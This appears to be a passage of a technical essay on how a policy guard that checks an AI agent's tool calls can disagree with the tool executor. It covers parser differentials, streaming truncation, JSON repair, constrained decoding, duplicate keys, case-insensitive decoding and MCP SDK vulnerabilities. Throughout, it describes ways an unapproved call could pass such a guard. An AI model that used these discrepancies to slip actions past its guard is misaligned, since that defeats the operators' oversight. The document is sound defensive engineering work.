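The automation saves a lot of work on small parsers. For a pair with five states in total, the researchers took two weeks to write a proof by hand, while Leapfrog took six seconds on a laptop. It also confirmed that a compiler had preserved the meaning of a router's parser, which the researchers were still unsure about after a few days of working by hand. Larger parsers required much more time and memory. Comparing a data-centre switch's parser with an identical copy took about 23 hours and 404 gigabytes of memory, and the same test on the parser for an internet provider's router ran out of memory.

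In one experiment, Doenges and colleagues compared a strict parser with a lenient one that accepts more packets, and showed that whenever both accept a packet, their stored values correspond. This is almost exactly the premise that a guard needs. The check took less than two minutes. However, while they had a Coq lemma connecting the method to equality of accepted packets, they say only that they believe the technique is sound for relations between stored values.

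Applying this method to tool calls would be difficult. The parser model has no stack, so it cannot represent unlimited nesting, and variable-length fields are slow to check. Comparing parsers for at most two packet options of up to six bytes each took nearly 16 hours. JSON text consists largely of variable-length fields, and converting decimal digits to floating point would add arithmetic that these packet parsers do not perform.

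### What a verified parser proves

A developer can prove each parser correct against a specification instead of comparing the two finished parsers. Parsers have been a weak point even in verified software. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and *A Verified Packrat Parser Interpreter for Parsing Expression Grammars* (2020) lists the compiler's parser among its few identifiable weaknesses.

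"Verified parser" can refer to several properties. In the table, p is the parser and s is the serializer.

| Property | Meaning | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Every value p returns is one the specification assigns to the input | The parser returns the wrong refund |
| Completeness | p accepts every valid input | The parser refuses a valid refund |
| Single reading | The specification assigns each input at most one value | Two correct parsers return different refunds |
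| Round trip | p(s(v)) = v for every value v | Writing a refund out and parsing it changes the refund |
| Non-malleability | Each value has at most one accepted spelling | Two different byte strings represent the same refund |

Soundness alone is a weak requirement, since a parser that rejects everything is sound. *Intrinsic Verification of Parsers and Formal Grammar Theory in Dependent Lambek Calculus* therefore also requires a parser to show that any string it rejects belongs to a second grammar, which shares no strings with the first. An incomplete parser is less of a problem for a guard than for most programs, because refusing a valid refund does not violate the policy.

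A specification can itself be ambiguous. *EverParse* (Ramananandro, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. One TLS message can take several forms, but no field states which form the sender used, so the receiver has to infer it from context. Other researchers demonstrated an attack in which a client interprets one form as another. Verifying a parser against that specification would not remove the ambiguity.

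EverParse, the tool the paper introduces, generates parsers and serializers for binary messages. A developer describes the format in a small language like the one internet standards use. EverParse turns the description into a formal specification and code, and the proof checker F\* verifies the code against the specification. Most of the code combines small parsers from a library whose properties the researchers had already proved.

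Two parsers can be combined to read consecutive values only if the first stops at the same place whatever follows. JSON numbers alone do not meet this condition, because `12` followed directly by `3` becomes `123`. The library's proof for pairs therefore requires that later bytes cannot change the first parser's result. *ZipLex* (2025) handles the same problem for lexers, which split text into tokens such as words and symbols. It proves that printing a sequence of tokens and reading it back returns the same sequence, provided that each neighbouring pair meets a condition that makes it safe to print side by side.

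For the TLS formats, Ramananandro and colleagues wrote 1,601 lines of description, from which EverParse generated about 69,500 lines of F\* and 192,000 lines of C. Verification took 46 minutes. Bitcoin's block format needed 31 lines and about two minutes. Much of the human effort went into the proofs behind the shared library. Connecting the new TLS parsers to an existing program still required changing thousands of lines across 38 files.

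Early verified parsers were slow. *TRX* (2011) reports that its verified parser took 128.9 seconds on an XML benchmark, against 2.3 seconds for a standard Java parser. EverParse's Bitcoin validator was about 30 times as fast as the code in Bitcoin's main client, but Ramananandro and colleagues caution that the test did not represent real use. The client's code builds objects in memory, whereas theirs checks the bytes in place and leaves retrieving the fields for later.

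Text formats have verified tools as well. *CoStar* (Lasser, Casinghino and colleagues, 2021) presents a context-free parser proved sound and complete in Coq. It aims to address the limitations of earlier verified parsers, which handled few grammars, might not terminate or ran slowly on real formats. *Verbatim++* (Egolf, Lasser and Fisher, 2022) verifies a lexer, the tool used before parsing, whose running time on JSON data grows roughly linearly with input size. *Coqlex* (2023) measured a fixed overhead of two seconds for that lexer at any input size, which would matter to a guard that started a new process for every call.

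A proof about JSON syntax may leave important behavior unspecified. The JSON example in the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Json_Parser* represents an object as a list of name-value pairs, which allows the same name to appear twice. Later code then has to select which copy to use, as the two parts of CouchDB did.

*Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) gives a more complete result for binary data. It presents a verified parser and serializer for CBOR, a binary format with a structure similar to JSON's. CBOR's deterministic encoding is a restricted form meant to give each value exactly one byte sequence, and the paper contains the first proof that it does. The paper also reports that the verified code is competitive in speed and memory use with common unverified libraries.

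### One verified parser and one unverified executor

Suppose a team replaces the guard's JSON library with a verified one and leaves the executor alone. Let R be the specification, a set of pairs (b, a) in which the string b means the action a. Parser agreement then follows from three facts:

```text
Guard is sound:      G(b) = a  implies  (b, a) is in R
Executor is sound:   E(b) = c  implies  (b, c) is in R
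Single reading:      (b, a) and (b, c) in R  imply  a = c
```

If both parsers accept b, then both results are in R by the first two facts, and they are equal by the third. Completeness is unnecessary, because agreement only concerns strings that both parsers accept. But a proof about the guard's parser establishes only the first fact, and perhaps the third. Nothing has been proved about E, so the executor can still round the account number.

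The round-trip property has the same limit. A verified library comes with a proof that its own parser, G, recovers what its serializer, s, wrote, so G(s(a)) = a. A guard that rewrites calls needs E(s(a)) = a, where E is the executor's parser and may be a different program from G. Non-malleability does not guarantee agreement either, because a guard might accept only one spelling of each refund while the executor reads that spelling as a different refund.

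Both proofs also have to use the same R. One specification of JSON could define numbers as exact decimals and another as 64-bit floating point. A library that is sound for the first would read account number 9007199254740993 exactly, while a library that is sound for the second would round it to 9007199254740992.

Teams that screen database queries ran into this problem years ago. Their validators parse a query before the database does and reject structures that the application should never produce. Sassaman and colleagues found that several of these tools used a general SQL grammar or a separate parser, without proof that it was equivalent to the target database's grammar. A validator that assumed one byte per character could disagree with a PostgreSQL server using a multibyte encoding about where a quoted string ended. Dejector, an earlier tool that Sassaman and colleagues describe, avoided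 this by using PostgreSQL's own lexer and grammar, so each version of Dejector worked with only one version of the database's parser.

Sassaman and colleagues are generally sceptical of adding a monitor to a vulnerable program. To recognize harmful input, the monitor has to reproduce the program's parsing, so the designers have replaced the problem of validating input with that of proving two programs equivalent. This objection applies to a guard in front of an arbitrary tool, and it is especially serious for tools that take shell commands. It is weaker for a refund tool with three simple fields, where the set of allowed strings can be small enough to analyze.

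If the team controls both programs, it can generate both parsers from one verified source. The CBOR library comes in C and Rust versions produced from the same verified code, so a guard in one language and an executor in the other would share a specification. The claim that they agree would depend on the correctness of the tools that translate the code into C and Rust. The messages would also have to use CBOR, whereas MCP uses JSON.

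### Tolerant and strict parsers

A strict parser makes agreement easier to prove, but an older tradition in internet engineering favours tolerant parsers. Jon Postel, who edited many early internet standards, advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. In *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) credit this advice with a fundamental role in the internet's design but argue for changing it.

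The argument for tolerance is that different people will interpret parts of a standard differently when they implement it, and many programs could not communicate if every program rejected every deviation. In 1980, Postel wrote that a receiver should accept messages with technical errors "where the meaning is still clear". A later standard adds that programs must cope with change. For example, if a protocol defines four error codes, software should not fail when it receives a fifth.

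Tolerant parsing has some of the same benefits for tool calls. A model may write a number as a string or leave a stray comma at the end of a list. If the parser repairs the mistake, the customer doesn't have to wait for another attempt.

Sassaman and colleagues reply that misreadings of the principle have made software insecure. Whether a faulty message has a clear meaning depends on every other message the protocol allows, because the fault may have turned one valid message into something close to another. They conclude that a receiver can safely tolerate faults only if the format is simple and unambiguous, and they propose the rule "Be definite about what you accept" as a stricter reading of Postel. They note that the later standard also warned programmers to expect malicious senders. They agree with Eric Allman, another critic, that the principle should be applied in moderation, but doubt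 that this is possible while formats remain complex.

A guard is at risk when its parser and the executor's are both tolerant and repair the same input separately. A model that writes amounts in the German style might send `"amount": "42,50"`. The guard's parser could treat the comma as a decimal mark and get 42.50, while the executor's removes it as a thousands separator and gets 4250. The guard then approves a refund below the 500 limit, and the executor pays 4250. If either parser rejected the string, no money would move. A single repair before the guard would also be safe if the guard and the executor both received the repaired value.

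Strictness probably causes fewer problems here than it did on the early internet. A programmer in 1980 could not correct software that a stranger ran on another network. An agent program can return an error to the model and ask for a new call, and the organization that deploys the guard often controls the tool as well. Neither is guaranteed, and an organization that relies on an outside company's tool is closer to Postel's situation.

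Unknown fields are harder to settle. Sassaman and colleagues consider the fifth error code safe to accept because its field has a fixed length and does not affect how the parser interprets the rest of the message. A parser can likewise find the other fields in a JSON object when one is unfamiliar, but the unfamiliar field may change what the executor does. Suppose the shop adds an optional `goodwill_credit`, which the refund service pays on top of the amount. A guard written before the change would ignore the new field, check only that `amount` is below 500, and could allow a total payment over the limit. The guard therefore has to reject any call with fields that its policy does not cover, or remove those fields before passing the call on.

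## Finding the tool call in the model's output

Before a guard can check a refund, another program, usually the inference server, has to find the refund in the model's output. An error here normally affects the guard and the executor alike, because both work from the call that the server extracted. The customer may get a wrong refund or none, but the two programs still agree, and a verified guard's guarantee still holds. The guarantee may not hold if the guard reads a call while it is still arriving, or if the proof relies on the server to keep calls within the schema.

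### Three ways to write the same refund

Models learn a format for tool calls in training. Most formats belong to one of three groups, shown here in simplified form.

| Format | The refund's arguments | Type of the amount |
|---|---|---|
| JSON between markers | `{"account_number": 9314067825501847, "amount": 42.50}` | Number, because it has no quotation marks |
| XML-like parameters | `<account_number>9314067825501847</account_number><amount>42.50</amount>` | Not marked |
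| Python-style call | `issue_refund(account_number=9314067825501847, amount=42.50)` | Number, by Python's rules |

The application expects JSON, so the server has to translate the other two formats. Text between XML-like tags has no type. The parser can look up the type in the tool's schema and write the number `42.50`, or it can keep the string `"42.50"`. It also needs a rule for line breaks next to a tag, which may or may not belong to the value. An extra line break makes no difference to an amount, but it could add an empty line to a file. A Python-style call distinguishes strings from numbers but writes some values differently from JSON, such as `None` for `null`.

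Formats also vary within each group. Red Hat contrasts a JSON format that puts the values under `arguments` with one that puts them under `parameters`. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)* describes the grammar of Google's Gemma 4 as custom and not JSON, with special delimiters around strings.

### Matching the parser to the model

The format can change between releases of the same model. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing*, part of the documentation for its Dynamo inference software, lists a different parser for each of DeepSeek V3, V3.1 and V3.2. Qwen2.5 models write JSON between their markers, while Qwen3-Coder and Qwen3.5 write XML-like elements there.

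The operator therefore has to name the parser for the exact release in a start-up flag, which is `--tool-call-parser` in vLLM. Operators can register their own parser if no built-in one fits. They can also set the chat template, which turns the conversation, the tool declarations and any earlier calls into the model's prompt. The template has to match the parser because it affects how the model writes its calls.

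In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on vLLM with 200 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calling. With the settings documented for the wider Qwen2.5 family, the server found no calls. Replacing only the template or only the parser made no difference, but replacing both produced 196 parsed calls.

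Under the original settings, 166 of the 200 responses already contained a JSON call, and the server reported no errors. In a separate test on simulated retail tasks, the researchers found 789 responses with unparsed calls, all of which lacked the markers around the JSON. They also replayed 4,254 responses from all their experiments and found that the configured parser had not rejected any call it should have accepted, so it was working as designed but expected a different format from the one the model used.

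A mismatch like this does not break the shop's refund policy, because no refund goes out, but it is hard to notice. The application receives a successful response with an empty list of calls, just as it would if the model had not written a call. Logs of these responses can also mislead someone comparing models. Wang and Sang tested five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, and the server reported zero calls for each. However, the number of responses that seemed to contain an unparsed call rose from 0 in 100 for the smallest model to 80 in 100 for the largest. These counts are approximate, because the text classifier used to produce them was right in 36 of the 40 positive cases checked by people.

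Red Hat warns that a model update can cause the same failure in an agent that used to work, although it gives no measurements. A team can catch the failure by requesting a known call after every change of model, template or server version and comparing the returned arguments with the expected ones. The test should run in the mode the agent uses, because a server may handle forced calls differently from calls the model chooses to make.

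### Where a call starts and ends

When its format matches the model's, the parser looks for the opening marker and treats any text before it as ordinary output for the user. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the server must separate that too. For the Kimi K2.5 thinking models, NVIDIA advises operators to pair the tool-call parser with a matching reasoning parser. If the reasoning isn't cleanly separated, the tool-call parser can take arguments from it. For example, the reasoning might include a refund of 45.20, based on a misreading of the order, before the model outputs a call with the corrected amount of 42.50. The server should extract only the amount in the call.

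The end of the call can be ambiguous too. An agent that edits documentation about tool calling may write the closing marker inside a string argument. A parser that searches for the marker would cut the call off there, while one that decodes the JSON from its opening brace would treat the marker as part of the string and continue to the matching brace.

Some parsers, such as Dynamo's fallback parser, use no start or end markers. NVIDIA recommends a model-specific parser for production. Parsing without markers is difficult because JSON in a response is not always a call. If a developer asks the shop's agent what a refund request looks like, the model may answer with an example that isn't meant to be run.

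Researchers who test many models often use tolerant extraction anyway. The parser in *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), a benchmark of small models, removes code-block markers, takes everything from the first opening brace to the last closing brace, and decodes that. The paper also reports how often the entire response is valid JSON, so readers can tell how much the extraction helped. The parser in *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tries several formats in order, stops at the first that yields a call, and accepts six names for the field containing the tool's name. If a response contains an example in one format and the real call in another, the order of formats could determine which one the parser returns.

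### Several calls in one response

A model may output two refund calls at once, either in a list or as separate calls with their own markers. The brace-to-brace method fails on separate calls because it extracts both objects and any text between them, which together are not valid JSON. Other parsers return only the first call, and Red Hat points out that an agent can then lose the rest without an error.

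Software can also be set to drop calls deliberately. In a training experiment by Wang and Sang, the software ran at most one call per response. Of 16,844 responses with calls, 40 contained more than one, and the software left 68 calls unexecuted. This was rare, but a dropped call could mean that a customer receives only one of two refunds. A program that limits the number of calls should therefore tell the model which ones it did not run.

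Each call needs an identifier so that the model can match results to requests. Two refunds may finish in a different order from the one the model requested them in, and matching by position would then attach a failure to the wrong customer. Identifiers can also change before they reach the prompt. Mistral's chat template raises an exception unless they have the form it expects, so the adapted template in vLLM keeps only the last nine digits. The prompt then contains a shorter identifier than the one the application stored. Code that compares the two must allow for this, and the last nine digits must be unique within the conversation.

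### A stream that stops inside a number

Servers often send output in chunks while the model is still writing. Dynamo's vLLM processor sends the first chunk immediately and then, by default, collects 20 tokens at a time, according to NVIDIA's *Frontend Processor Fallback*. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word or number, so a chunk can end in the middle of a value.

To see how software handles this, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, cut JSON arguments at ten points and gave each fragment to six parsers. One cut fell inside the number 12:

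```text
complete call:   {"action": "read", "count": 12}
received:        {"action": "read", "count": 1
partial parser:  {"action": "read", "count": 1}
strict parser:   error
```

The partial parser, from the agent framework LangChain, added the missing brace and returned a count of 1, although the model had been writing 12. Python's strict parser and two Go parsers rejected the fragment. Another framework passed it on as unparsed text.

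A JSON string ends with a quotation mark and an object with a brace, but a number has no closing mark, so a parser that has received only `1` cannot determine whether another digit will follow. Partial parsing is useful for showing a user how a form is filling in, but it is unsuitable for a guard. If the guard checked a refund of 4250 when only `42` had arrived, it would allow the refund because 42 is below 500, and the executor would pay 4250 once the call was complete.

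The guard therefore has to wait for the whole call. A closed connection does not prove that the call is complete, because the server may have crashed or the model may have reached its output limit. Many APIs report why generation stopped, and if the reason was a length limit, the agent program should discard any unfinished call.

### Repairing a malformed call or rejecting it

LangChain's added brace is an example of automatic JSON repair, which can avoid another attempt. Wang and Sang provide some evidence that tolerant extraction helps. They ran a separate JSON extractor on 100 of the BFCL responses in which the server had found no calls. It recovered 97 calls that fitted their schemas, and 92 of those passed the benchmark's official check, without any new output from the model.

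That extractor looked for JSON that was already there, which is less risky than supplying characters that the model did not write. The difference is clearer for individual faults:

| Fault | Repair | Effect on the refund |
|---|---|---|
| A code block around a complete object | Remove the code-block markers | None |
| An extra comma before the closing brace | Delete the comma | None, if the object is otherwise complete |
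| `parameters` instead of `arguments` | Treat the names as equivalent | None, unless the call contains both |
| The text ends after `"amount": 4` | Add a closing brace | May pay 4 instead of 42.50 |

The first three repairs can keep every value the model wrote. The last one turns an unfinished value into a finished one. The guard cannot detect this, because a refund of 4 is within the limit and both programs read it the same way. The shop would see a successful refund, and the customer would be 38.50 short.

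Rejecting a malformed call takes time, and a weak model may repeat the mistake on the next attempt. Still, for a tool that moves money or changes data, it seems sensible to allow only repairs that cannot alter a value and to reject calls that need any other repair. Repairs can be more lenient for a search tool, because a truncated query usually wastes only one search. Any repair should happen before the guard runs, as with the German-style amount.

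Rejection is also better than silently ignoring a field. Red Hat describes parsers that expect `arguments`, receive `parameters`, and pass an empty set of values to the tool. A tool whose arguments are all optional would then run with its defaults.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding prevents many malformed calls by limiting what the model can write. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the server converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. The constraint acts between those two operations:

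1. The engine compiles the tool's schema into a grammar before generation.
2. As the model writes, a parser keeps track of its position in the grammar, including which objects are open.
3. From that position, the engine works out which tokens could come next in a valid document.
4. It sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity. The server then picks one of the permitted tokens, and the parser advances.

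Masking is the usual name for the last step. A score of minus infinity gives a token a probability of zero, and the permitted tokens share the whole probability in their original proportions. If p(t) is the model's original probability for token t, the new one is:

```text
p'(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(u) over all permitted tokens u)   if t is permitted
p'(t) = 0                                                  otherwise
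```

Suppose the model has written an account number and then `"amount": 42.5`. The next token can be another digit, a closing brace, or a comma (because the optional currency could still follow), but not a letter or a quotation mark.

One token may cover several steps in the grammar. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token made of two closing braces. In the refund call, the first brace would close the arguments and the second would close the object around them. The token is valid only if both objects already have their required fields, so the parser must check the outer object before allowing it.

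Checking the entire vocabulary at every step would be slow. For each position in the grammar, XGrammar, a widely used engine, sorts tokens in advance into those that are always valid, those that are never valid and those whose validity depends on the surrounding objects. Only the last group needs checking during generation. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that also handles responses that mix prose with calls. The engine leaves the text unconstrained until the model writes a tag that opens a call, applies the grammar for that tool, then lifts the constraint when the call ends. In the paper's tests, this added at most 6% to the total response time.

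### What the schema guarantee covers

The guarantee depends on three conditions:

```text
If    every document the grammar permits satisfies the schema,
      the engine masks every token of the arguments, and
      generation ends where the grammar permits an end,
then  the arguments the model wrote satisfy the schema.
```

The first condition can fail because JSON Schema has many features and engines support only some of them. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected about 10,000 schemas from real software and counted how many each engine accepted and how many led to a valid document in a test run. The table gives the results for function-calling schemas and for a hard set from GitHub, whose schemas each have 100 to 500 fields.

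| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid output | Hard set: accepted | Hard set: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | – | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |

OpenAI's figures come from a different model, so they are not directly comparable with the others. Timeouts count as failures and account for much of Outlines' low score. Even so, the rows show two ways of handling unsupported features. OpenAI's service rejected most of the hard schemas but produced valid output for nearly all it accepted. XGrammar accepted far more, but fewer than half of those led to valid output.

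Geng and colleagues examined the cause with the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 feature categories. XGrammar permitted at least one invalid document in 38 categories, and Guidance in one. But Guidance failed to compile a schema in 25 categories, and XGrammar in only three. Developers can learn from a compilation error that a rule is unsupported, but they get no such warning when an engine permits invalid documents. These results are from January 2025 and the engines have changed since, so a team should test its own schemas on the version it runs. The test has to include invalid calls the engine should block, because a capable model may produce valid output even when the engine enforces nothing.

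An engine can also be too strict, excluding valid calls even though its guarantee still holds. One cause is field order. JSON allows any order, and an automaton that accepts every order has to track which fields the model has already written. Cao and colleagues prove that this takes at least 2ᵏ states for k required fields, or more than a million for 20. They work on diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once. Earlier exact methods for these models avoided the growth in states by fixing the order. Cao and colleagues' engine allows any order by storing the list of written fields outside the automaton. Allowing any order raised the accuracy of one diffusion model, DiffusionGemma, on BFCL from 37% to 82%.

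The second condition fails if the constraint never starts. An engine triggered by an opening tag does nothing when the model writes a call without one. Constraining the whole response has a different risk. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that output constraints can suppress tool calls altogether. In one set of more than 200 queries, neither the API's structured field nor the raw text contained any calls, so the parser was not the cause. A likely explanation is that a grammar for the final answer also masks the tokens that open a call.

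Truncation breaks the third condition. Masking ensures the model could still complete a valid document, but the output limit can stop it first. Wang and Sang had to turn off reasoning in Qwen3 models because it used up the output limit before any call appeared.

Even when all three conditions hold, the values may be wrong. Li and colleagues found that with XGrammar-2, every call that four Llama models made on BFCL fitted its schema, but 33% of the smallest model's calls were correct, compared with 86% of the largest model's. Without the constraint, the figures were 6% and 46%. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found that masking corrected prices written as strings but left other faults. When a task needed two calls, the smallest model made only one, which the schema allowed, and another model wrote only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." in the body of an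 email. The study covers only 14 tasks, but *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) describes similar errors, including a location argument with an unwanted landmark copied from the user's message.

The constraint can contribute to a wrong value. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a model is about to write 89,000. The engine blocks the comma, and the model, forced into an unfamiliar sequence, writes 890000. In the refund call, the engine permits a comma after the amount because a currency field may follow. If the model started to write 1,250, the engine would accept `1,` and then require a field name. The amount would be 1, and the call would satisfy the schema. On the three reasoning tasks the researchers tested, though, constrained output was nearly always slightly more accurate than unconstrained output,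 so such cases may be uncommon.

Masking can also prevent a call to the wrong tool. Llama 3.1 8B was supposed to test its code with a tool, but in 22 of 100 tasks it tried to call the function it had been asked to write. When Wang and Sang turned on vLLM's strict setting, these calls disappeared, and the model solved 61 tasks instead of 44.

A provider's strict mode may also need a different schema from the one the guard uses. In OpenAI's strict mode, a missing currency arrives as `null`, so a guard that still used the original declaration would need a separate rule for `null`.

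The guarantee covers only the text the model wrote, which later programs may rewrite, as vLLM's parser does. Two parsers can also disagree about a call that fits the schema. For example, the refund's account number fits its schema, but a JavaScript executor will still round it. The developer could add a `maximum` of 2⁵³ − 1 to the schema, which would keep larger numbers out of the call if the engine enforces that keyword. Some engines accept keywords they do not enforce, so the guard should check the limit itself.

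## Reading JSON arguments and applying the schema

When a complete refund call arrives, the guard and the executor must each turn its JSON text into arguments. A parser first builds an object from the names and values. Other code then compares the object with the tool's schema and may convert types, fill in defaults or drop fields. In the earlier notation, G and E include all of these steps, because the policy applies to the final arguments. Two programs can follow every relevant standard and still get different arguments from the same refund call.

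### What the JSON standards leave open

Two organizations publish JSON standards and intend them to define the same grammar. Ecma International's version, TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, defines which texts are valid and leaves their meaning to other standards and to the programs that use them. It describes JSON as "agnostic about the semantics of numbers". *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the internet standard also known as RFC 8259, adds advice on which texts all programs are likely to read the same way.

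The two standards also treat invalid text differently. TC39 wants programs to reject it, while Bray lets parsers accept extensions to the grammar, so a parser that tolerates an extra comma conforms to Bray's standard but not to TC39's. Bray also lets parsers limit the size of a text, the depth of nesting, and the range and precision of numbers. Limits on size and depth usually lead to a rejection, so the guard's guarantee still holds, but a limit on precision can change a value.

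Applying a schema requires further choices, because JSON Schema specifies which documents are valid but not what a program should do with a missing or unexpected field.

| Choice | Common readings | When a policy would care |
|---|---|---|
| A name appears twice in one object | Keep the first value, the last or both, or reject the call | The decision depends on that field |
| A name has different letter case from the schema | Treat it as the declared field, or as an unknown one | The decision depends on that field, or the tool has a default for it |
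| An integer is above 2⁵³ − 1 | Keep it exactly, round it or reject it | The integer identifies an account, an order or a file |
| A number is `NaN` or too large for floating point | Accept it, turn it into infinity or reject it | The policy compares the number with a limit |
| A number arrives in quotation marks | Keep the string, convert it or reject it | The policy sets a limit, or leading zeros matter |
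| An optional field is missing | Leave it out, add the schema's default or use an empty value | The default changes what the tool does |
| A field is not in the schema | Keep it, drop it or reject the call | The executor or a later program uses the field |
| The schema names no JSON Schema version | Apply older or newer rules | The policy relies on the schema to enforce a limit |
| A string contains JSON text | Leave it as text, or parse it again | The decision depends on a value inside the string |

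Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz measured many of these choices by giving identical bytes to twelve parser configurations and five schema validators. The parsers included Python's and Go's standard libraries and the server side of two official libraries for building MCP programs. Each parser either rejected the input or returned a decoded call with every value labelled by type, and the researchers' software compared the results for each pair.

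No pair of parsers differed on the ordinary control documents. The researchers built the other documents to expose differences, so the counts below show which choices parsers make differently but are little evidence of how often normal traffic would trigger those differences. The study also found that someone could exploit some of them to run a call the guard had not approved.

### Repeated names

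According to Bishop Fox, a security company, some developers repeat a name in order to store a comment, since JSON has no syntax for comments. In a refund, that might look like this:

```json
{"account_number": 9314067825501847, "amount": "late parcel", "amount": 42.50}
```

Because the object repeats a name, a parser that keeps the last value gets 42.50, and one that keeps the first gets the text `late parcel`. In Bray's standard, names "SHOULD be unique". The capitals mark a recommendation that programs may set aside for good reason. Bray warns that repeating a name has unpredictable results. Many parsers return only the last value, while others report an error or return every value.

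The ambiguity has been known for years. *JSON Lesson* (2013), a post on Bray's website, records his surprise that repeated names were legal and quotes JavaScript's rule that a later value overwrites an earlier one. Crockford's *JSON Duplicate Keys* (2013) proposed that a parser should reject a repeated name and must keep the last value if it did not. The 2017 standard has no such rule. In October 2025, a reader reported that the two JSON standards contradict each other on unique names, and the internet standard's reviewer rejected the report a day later (RFC Editor, *RFC Errata*, 2025).

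A guard may reject repeated names, because TC39 lets a program restrict the valid texts it will process. The practical risk of repeated names may be smaller than the wording of the standards suggests. In Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz's tests, the disagreements over exact repeats came from a Python parser they had configured to keep the first value. By default, Python keeps the last, as JavaScript does. But real systems sometimes contain a parser that keeps the first, as the CouchDB flaw showed.

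Models do not seem to be a common source of repeated names. None appeared in the calls from the ten models in the study, even when the models were asked for both values. For seven of the models, however, an API or router had already parsed the call, which would have removed any repeated name. The raw text was visible for the other three models, and it contained no repeated names in 195 trials. If a repeated name reaches the guard, a program between the model and the guard is therefore a likely source.

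### Letter case and typed decoders

Some parsers return a generic object with whatever names the text contains. Others, called typed decoders here, fill in a structure whose fields the programmer has declared. A typed decoder has to match each name in the text to a declared field, and Go's original JSON library ignores letter case when matching.

Suppose a model capitalizes the currency field in a refund to a customer who paid in euros. The guard uses Go's original library, and the executor looks up `currency` in a generic JavaScript object:

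```text
b:         "amount": 42.50, "Currency": "EUR"
guard:     amount = 42.50, currency = "EUR"
executor:  amount = 42.50, no currency, so the tool uses "USD"
```

The guard approves a refund in euros, but the customer receives dollars. Each program handles the name reasonably, and neither reports an error.

This difference in parser design accounts for most of the disagreements over names in the study. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested parsers on 22 documents with repeated names, variations in case or names that differed by an invisible character. Of the 55 pairs of parsers in use in real software, 43 read at least one document differently. In 30 of those 43 pairs, one parser returned a generic object and the other filled in declared fields. The two official MCP kits, which both fill in declared fields, agreed on all 22 documents.

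A team can therefore learn a lot by checking which kind of parser the guard and the tool each use. These disagreements appeared most often when the guard validated a generic object and the tool filled a typed structure, which is a natural arrangement.

### A name-matching defect in the MCP Go kit

The official MCP SDK for Go read protocol messages with Go's standard decoder, so a field declared as `method` matched `Method` and `METHOD` too. The decoder also treated two non-English letters as `s` and `k`. GitHub Advisory Database's *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026) describes the defect (CVE-2026-27896).

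The protocol did not allow this. MCP messages follow JSON-RPC, a standard way of asking another program to run a function, and the JSON-RPC Working Group (2010) requires parameter names to match exactly, "including case". The Python and TypeScript kits matched names exactly and would have rejected the same messages. A policy program that looked for exact names could have missed a message that the Go kit then acted on. *CVE-2026-27896 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists the defect as an interpretation conflict and gives GitHub's severity score of 7.0 out of 10.

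The SDK's schema validation had already become case-sensitive in version 0.5.0 as a consequence of other fixes, according to NewReleases' *github modelcontextprotocol/go-sdk v0.5.0*. The message decoder ignored case until version 1.3.1, so for several releases the same library applied two rules for matching names.

The maintainers fixed the defect in February 2026 by switching to the segmentio/encoding library's decoder, which distinguished upper from lower case. In March, GitHub Advisory Database's *Improper handling of null Unicode character when parsing JSON in github.com/modelcontextprotocol/go-sdk* (2026) reported a fault in the new decoder. When comparing names, it ignored an invisible null character at the end, so two different names could fill the same field, and the later value replaced the earlier one. GitHub rated this fault 8.2 for severity, higher than the original defect. Francesco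 Lacerenza of the security company Doyensec found both faults, and version 1.4.1 of the kit uses a corrected decoder.

A team that replaces a parser should therefore compare the guard and the executor again, even if the new parser is stricter in the respect that prompted the change. This also applies to Go's own replacement. Go 1.27, released in August 2026, added a second JSON library, `encoding/json/v2`, which rejects repeated names (Go, 2026). It also matches letter case exactly, as a comment in Go's test code confirms. When Go's developers introduced an experimental version of the library, they justified the stricter default by noting that a repeated name leaves a JSON value with no agreed meaning (Go, 2025).

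Updating Go does not change how an existing guard reads names, because the original library keeps its old behavior even though it now runs on the new code. Developers have to switch to the new library themselves. Go's *encoding/json/v2 Migration Guide* also lists differences in how the two libraries write data. For example, the old library writes an uninitialized list as `null`, and the new one writes it as `[]`. If a guard rewrites calls, changing its library could give the executor an empty list where it used to receive `null`, and some tools treat the two differently.

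### Numbers and text

Bray's standard describes the same limit of 2⁵³ − 1 that causes trouble for the shop's account number. Under I-JSON, a stricter profile of JSON published by the RFC Editor, a sender cannot assume that the receiver handles more precision than floating point provides. Both documents warn the sender, but neither requires the receiver to reject a number it cannot represent.

How a program reads such a number depends on its code as well as its programming language. Go's JSON library reads the account number exactly if the programmer has declared the field as a 64-bit integer, but it uses floating point by default when decoding the call into a generic object. A guard and an executor could therefore disagree even if both use the same version of the same Go library.

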